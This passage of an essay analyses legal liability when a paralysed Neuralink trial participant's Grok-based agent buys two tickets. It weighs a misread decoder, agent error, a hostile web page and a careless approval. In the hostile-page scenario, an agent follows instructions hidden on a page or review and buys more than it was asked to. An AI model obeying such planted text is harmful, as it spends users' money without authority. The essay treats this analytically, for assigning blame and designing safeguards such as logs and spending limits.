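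Another part of section 10 seems more promising. If both sides have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid being bound by an error the procedure would have caught. The Future of Privacy Forum describes payment protocols that let a seller check the limits of an agent's authority. Schock's agent could send a signed limit of one refundable ticket with the order. A seller that had agreed to check such limits, and did not, probably could not hold him to an order for two. This would protect him whatever went wrong after he set the limit, unless the limit came from the same misread sentence as the order.

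### Permission to enter the seller's site

An agent also has to enter the seller's website to buy anything, and some sellers forbid agents. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. On 9 March 2026 a federal judge, Maxine Chesney, temporarily barred the assistant. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026) explains that Chesney thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had.

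On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban, but it did not rule that a user's permission overrides a website's refusal. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, traces the decision to the meaning of "access" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. Comet runs on the customer's own computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the customer, with the assistant's help, was the one accessing Amazon's system. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). Amazon soon tried again to block Perplexity, but the court left its ruling in place in September,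 according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Sellers will find it harder to use anti-hacking law to shut out an agent that someone like Schock depends on, but the court reached that result by treating the user as the person who acts. Eric Goldman, who hosts McCarthy's article and comments on it, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service, so a ticket seller with a similar ban might be able to cancel Schock's order or close his account. But they were uneasy about exposing ordinary users to criminal liability. The federal act also requires intentional access, so Schock should not be in breach of it if the agent started up because he mentioned Neuralink to his wife.

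The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, for what its assistant does, so it did not decide who pays for a second ticket. It was also judging Amazon's prospects at an early stage of the case. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that the result might change if the company controlled its agent more closely or its servers contacted the website directly. The cloud browser in Grok Bot presumably contacts websites directly, so its maker might count as the one accessing them. An agent running on Schock's own computer would be closer to Comet, and he might never know which kind he had.

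### What Grok's terms leave to the user

SpaceXAI, which makes Grok and calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI) in its consumer terms, updated those terms on 27 October 2026, two days before the video. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), "Agentic Actions" include web browsing, sending communications and dealing with financial institutions. The company disclaims responsibility for all these actions, and the user accepts the resulting costs. He also agrees to cover the company's losses and legal fees if someone makes a claim over his use of the service, and to bring any dispute in one of two Texas counties.

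Taken at face value, the consumer terms would make Schock pay for both tickets whatever the cause. One sentence makes users liable for the agentic actions "you direct", and he could argue that he never directed anyone to buy a second ticket, but a broader sentence a paragraph earlier has no such limit. The consumer terms may not have applied to him, however. Separate terms cover businesses and developers, and if Neuralink's engineers connected Grok as developers, Neuralink was the customer.

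The disclaimers apply only as far as the law permits. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts may refuse to enforce a contract that puts all the responsibility on the user if they find it unconscionable, meaning grossly one-sided. The terms are only between the user and Grok's maker, so they do not reduce what Neuralink owes a trial participant. A consent form also cannot make him give up his rights against Neuralink.

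Another clause forbids users from sharing their password or letting anyone else use their account. The rule is standard, but a paralysed man may need his wife to type the password, and he may then be in breach of the terms before the agent has done anything.

### Product liability

A consumer hurt by a defective product can sometimes recover damages from the manufacturer without a contract. In the United States this would probably not help with the tickets, because most states don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses and leave these losses to contract law. US courts also disagree on whether software is a product, though the implant plainly is one.

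Suppose instead that the decoder had misread a medicine order and Schock had become ill. He would have suffered a physical injury, but the implant's experimental status could still block his claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law bars many state-law claims over devices that have passed the FDA's full approval process, because the claims would add to federal requirements. An investigational device hasn't passed that process, but in *Martin v. Telectronics* (1997) a federal appeals court blocked state claims over an investigational pacemaker because the FDA had approved the terms of its study. Claims that a manufacturer broke federal rules have a better chance. A participant injured by an unproven device may therefore have fewer ways to sue than the buyer of an ordinary appliance.

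If the FDA never reviewed the link to Grok, Neuralink would find it harder to argue that federal approval of the study covers a fault in that link. Unusually, the company might then have an interest in showing that the agent was part of the device, and the participant might have reason to dispute it.

The European Union has taken another approach with its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). It brings AI systems under strict liability and makes it easier for claimants to prove their case, according to Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake*. Under strict liability, the injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers software as a product in its own right. If a manufacturer withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes the product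 was defective. The manufacturer also cannot exclude this liability in its terms.

The directive applies to products placed on the EU market or put into service there after 9 December 2026, so it doesn't cover a trial in Dallas. Even in Europe it would not cover the $180 wasted on two concert tickets, because it excludes purely financial loss. It compensates for death, injury, damaged property and the destruction of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. A European whose agent permanently deleted years of family e-mails could therefore have a claim.

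### The parties and the four causes

Assuming that US law applies and that the seller played no part in the mistake, the parties' positions are roughly these:

| Cause | Schock | Neuralink | SpaceXAI | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread word | Probably bound to the seller | The natural target, especially if he never saw the decoded text | Has a good defence, because Grok followed the text | Keeps the money unless it had reason to notice |
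| Agent error | Probably bound | Exposed if it chose Grok and added no confirmation step | The natural target, but protected by its terms | Same |
| Hostile page | Probably bound, with a claim against an attacker he may never find | Exposed if it gave the agent a payment card without limits | Exposed if it left out ordinary protections, subject to its terms | Same |
| Careless approval | In the weakest position | Exposed if the screen was hard to read or to refuse | Same, if it designed the screen | In the strongest position |

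If the seller planted the hidden text, Schock could ask a court to undo the purchase for fraud. The case is harder if a stranger hid the text in a customer review, because the seller had no part in the deception but still runs the site where it happened.

Schock might not win even against the most obvious defendant. The rule against recovering purely financial losses limits many negligence claims as well as product liability claims. Negligent misrepresentation, the basis of Moffatt's claim, is a partial exception, so what the engineers told Schock about the agent beforehand could matter more than the quality of their software. His card issuer may be more help than any of the potential defendants. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50, but it is debatable whether a purchase is unauthorised when he asked the agent to buy something.

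Being in the room doesn't make his wife the agent's supervisor, and she would rarely be liable for any of this. If she presses "approve" because he asked her to, the purchase is still his, much as UETA's comments attribute an order to a buyer when an employee types it with permission. If she approves something without asking him, or saves his card with the agent against his wishes, she might be held responsible.

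### The records that would settle it

Every row of the table depends on knowing what went wrong. The seller's order record cannot show this, because it is the same in all four cases. Someone would need to keep at least the following:

| Record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Brain signals during the command, the decoder version, and the sentences the decoder considered and rejected | Whether the decoder probably misread him |
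| The decoded text as Grok received it, with the time | What request the agent was working from |
| Every action, with a copy of each page as the agent read it | Where the agent departed from the request, and whether a page contained hidden instructions |
| The approval screen exactly as he saw it, and the signal that answered it | Whether he approved two tickets, and how easily he could have noticed |

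An investigator could check the possible causes in order. If the decoded text contains "a couple of tickets", the trouble began at or before the decoder. If the text is right but Grok put two tickets in the basket, the investigator should check the page Grok had just read. A hidden instruction there suggests an attack, while an ordinary page suggests that Grok made the mistake itself. A careless approval should be considered separately because it lets through an order that was already wrong, so two people or companies may share responsibility.

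The decoder's part is the hardest to prove, since only Schock knows what he meant to say. Stored brain signals would help. Engineers could run them through the decoder again and see whether "a refundable ticket" came a close second. Published error rates would help too. Suppose the decoder makes this sort of error in 2% of purchase requests, and that in another 0.5% the user really asks for two tickets and later denies it or misremembers (both figures are invented). In a dispute where the text has "a couple" and the user insists on one, the probability that the decoder was at fault is

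0.02 / (0.02 + 0.005) = 80%

Moffatt had to prove the claim on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it was more likely than not to be true. On these figures, Schock would meet that standard without any brain recordings. But Schock can't make the calculation unless Neuralink publishes the error rate.

Schock also needs access to the records, most of which the companies would hold. *Moffatt* is more useful here than on the main question. Air Canada could easily have shown what its bereavement fare was, but did not, and Rivers inferred that the evidence would not have helped the airline. A court could draw the same inference against a company that had the logs of a disputed purchase but did not produce them. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that logs can also help companies, by showing that a user did authorise a purchase. It would be fairer for Schock to have his own copy, in a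 form that nobody can alter unnoticed.

To limit what these records reveal about him, the system could keep only the commands, a few seconds of brain signals around each, and the steps of tasks that cost money or can't be undone. It could delete everything else after a day or so unless he reports a problem.

### Whether anyone is to blame

A court can decide who pays for the tickets without deciding whether anyone behaved badly. Some philosophers think that with learning machines there may be nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), gave the best-known version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

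1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The makers and users of a machine that learns can't predict in detail what it will do.
3. So neither is responsible for some of what it does.
4. The machine isn't a responsible agent either, so nobody is.

A BCI seems to widen the gap, because it can also be unclear whether the user acted. In *Doing Things with Thoughts*, Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues (2019) observe that a person lying perfectly still might be acting through such a device, whereas legal and philosophical theories of action often start from bodily movement. In *Legal Liabilities of BCI-Users*, Bublitz, Wolkenstein and colleagues (2019) ask whether the mixture of human and machine leaves gaps in users' liability.

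Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu (2020), in *When Thinking Is Doing*, think that action through a BCI should mostly count as ordinary action, and that the law should stop defining an act as a willed bodily movement. This seems right for Schock. When he deliberately thinks "buy a refundable ticket", he is asking for a ticket as surely as someone who types it. But they add that users can't fully control the brain states a device responds to, or foresee everything it will do with them. Some cases therefore deserve a different moral judgement. A false activation is an obvious example. The misread word is another, because Schock did act but did not ask for two tickets.

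None of this excuses the companies, and Matthias's argument is weakest in its step about prediction. Anyone who has seen a word error rate of 5.8% can predict that some purchases will go wrong, and can decide whether to show the user the text first, though nobody at Neuralink could have known that this particular sentence would come out wrong. Likewise, SpaceXAI knows that some pages are written to fool Grok, though it can't predict which will succeed. A designer who foresees a steady rate of errors and leaves out an easy precaution is responsible for the omission, even if each error comes as a surprise.

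The gap then shrinks to errors that happen even though everyone took reasonable care. It is not very troubling if nobody deserves blame for those, since people have accidents without machines too, but someone still has to bear the $180 loss.

### Control, benefit and prevention

The loss might fall on whoever had control. This works well when one party controlled the step that failed, and it would make Neuralink responsible for the decoder and SpaceXAI for the agent. It also explains why Schock should not pay for a false activation. It works poorly for the hostile page, because the person with the most control is a stranger who has disappeared. Control can also be nominal. Schock could have refused the purchase, but a click on "approve" is weak evidence of control, because only 13.6% of people with working hands refused a plainly dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment.

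Accountability could instead follow benefit. Companies profit from selling agents, so perhaps they should cover the resulting losses as a cost of business. But in the trial, Schock may benefit more than anyone. He can buy a ticket without asking another person, which would be worth much more to him than the convenience is to most users. If accountability depended on benefit, the people who most need an agent would pay the most for its mistakes, which seems perverse. His wife also benefits from having one fewer chore, but nobody would expect her to pay for the agent's mistakes.

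The ability to prevent the error is the most useful of these, provided we also count the cost of prevention. Suppose that 2% of purchases go wrong, at an average loss of $100, so the expected loss is $2 per purchase. A clear confirmation screen that catches 80% of the errors saves $1.60 per purchase. If it takes four seconds of Schock's time, valued at $20 an hour, it costs him about two cents. If his wife also watched for two minutes, her time would cost 67 cents at the same rate, but she could save at most the remaining 40 cents of expected loss. On these figures, which are rough and mostly invented, the duty should probably fall on whoever designs the screen rather than on his wife.

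The seller can sometimes prevent the loss most cheaply. Giving buyers an hour to cancel an order would deal with all four causes, and the seller would not need to know which had occurred. Desai and Riedl (2026) make a related case for technical remedies. They use the law of human agents to identify what could go wrong with AI agents, then argue that ordinary software design can address several of these problems, perhaps better than the law disciplines human agents. They point in particular to the separation between a program that makes requests and a server that accepts or rejects them. A payment server with a record that Schock had authorised one ticket could reject payment for a second.

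This approach leaves the user with some responsibility. If the screen was clear, he had time, and he could refuse as easily as accept, he was probably in the best position to prevent a careless approval, and denying that would be condescending. But the screen must suit the person using it, because a 15-second correction through an unreliable decoder gives him less chance to prevent an error than a tap on a phone would.

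During the trial, the simpler answer is for Neuralink to pay for the agent's mistakes. If six participants each made 50 purchases a year, and 2% went wrong at $100 each, the total would be $600 a year, probably less than a lawyer would charge to review the case. Neuralink chose to add the agent, holds most of the evidence and would learn about every error, because participants would have a reason to report them. A spending limit would cap the loss from any single mistake. Reimbursement might make some participants careless, but with only six people, the company could ask them what happened.

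Neuralink could not promise this so easily after a commercial launch. With 10,000 users and the same rates, the bill would be $1 million a year, and some claims would be false. Neuralink would then need the error rates and logs to decide which claims to pay.
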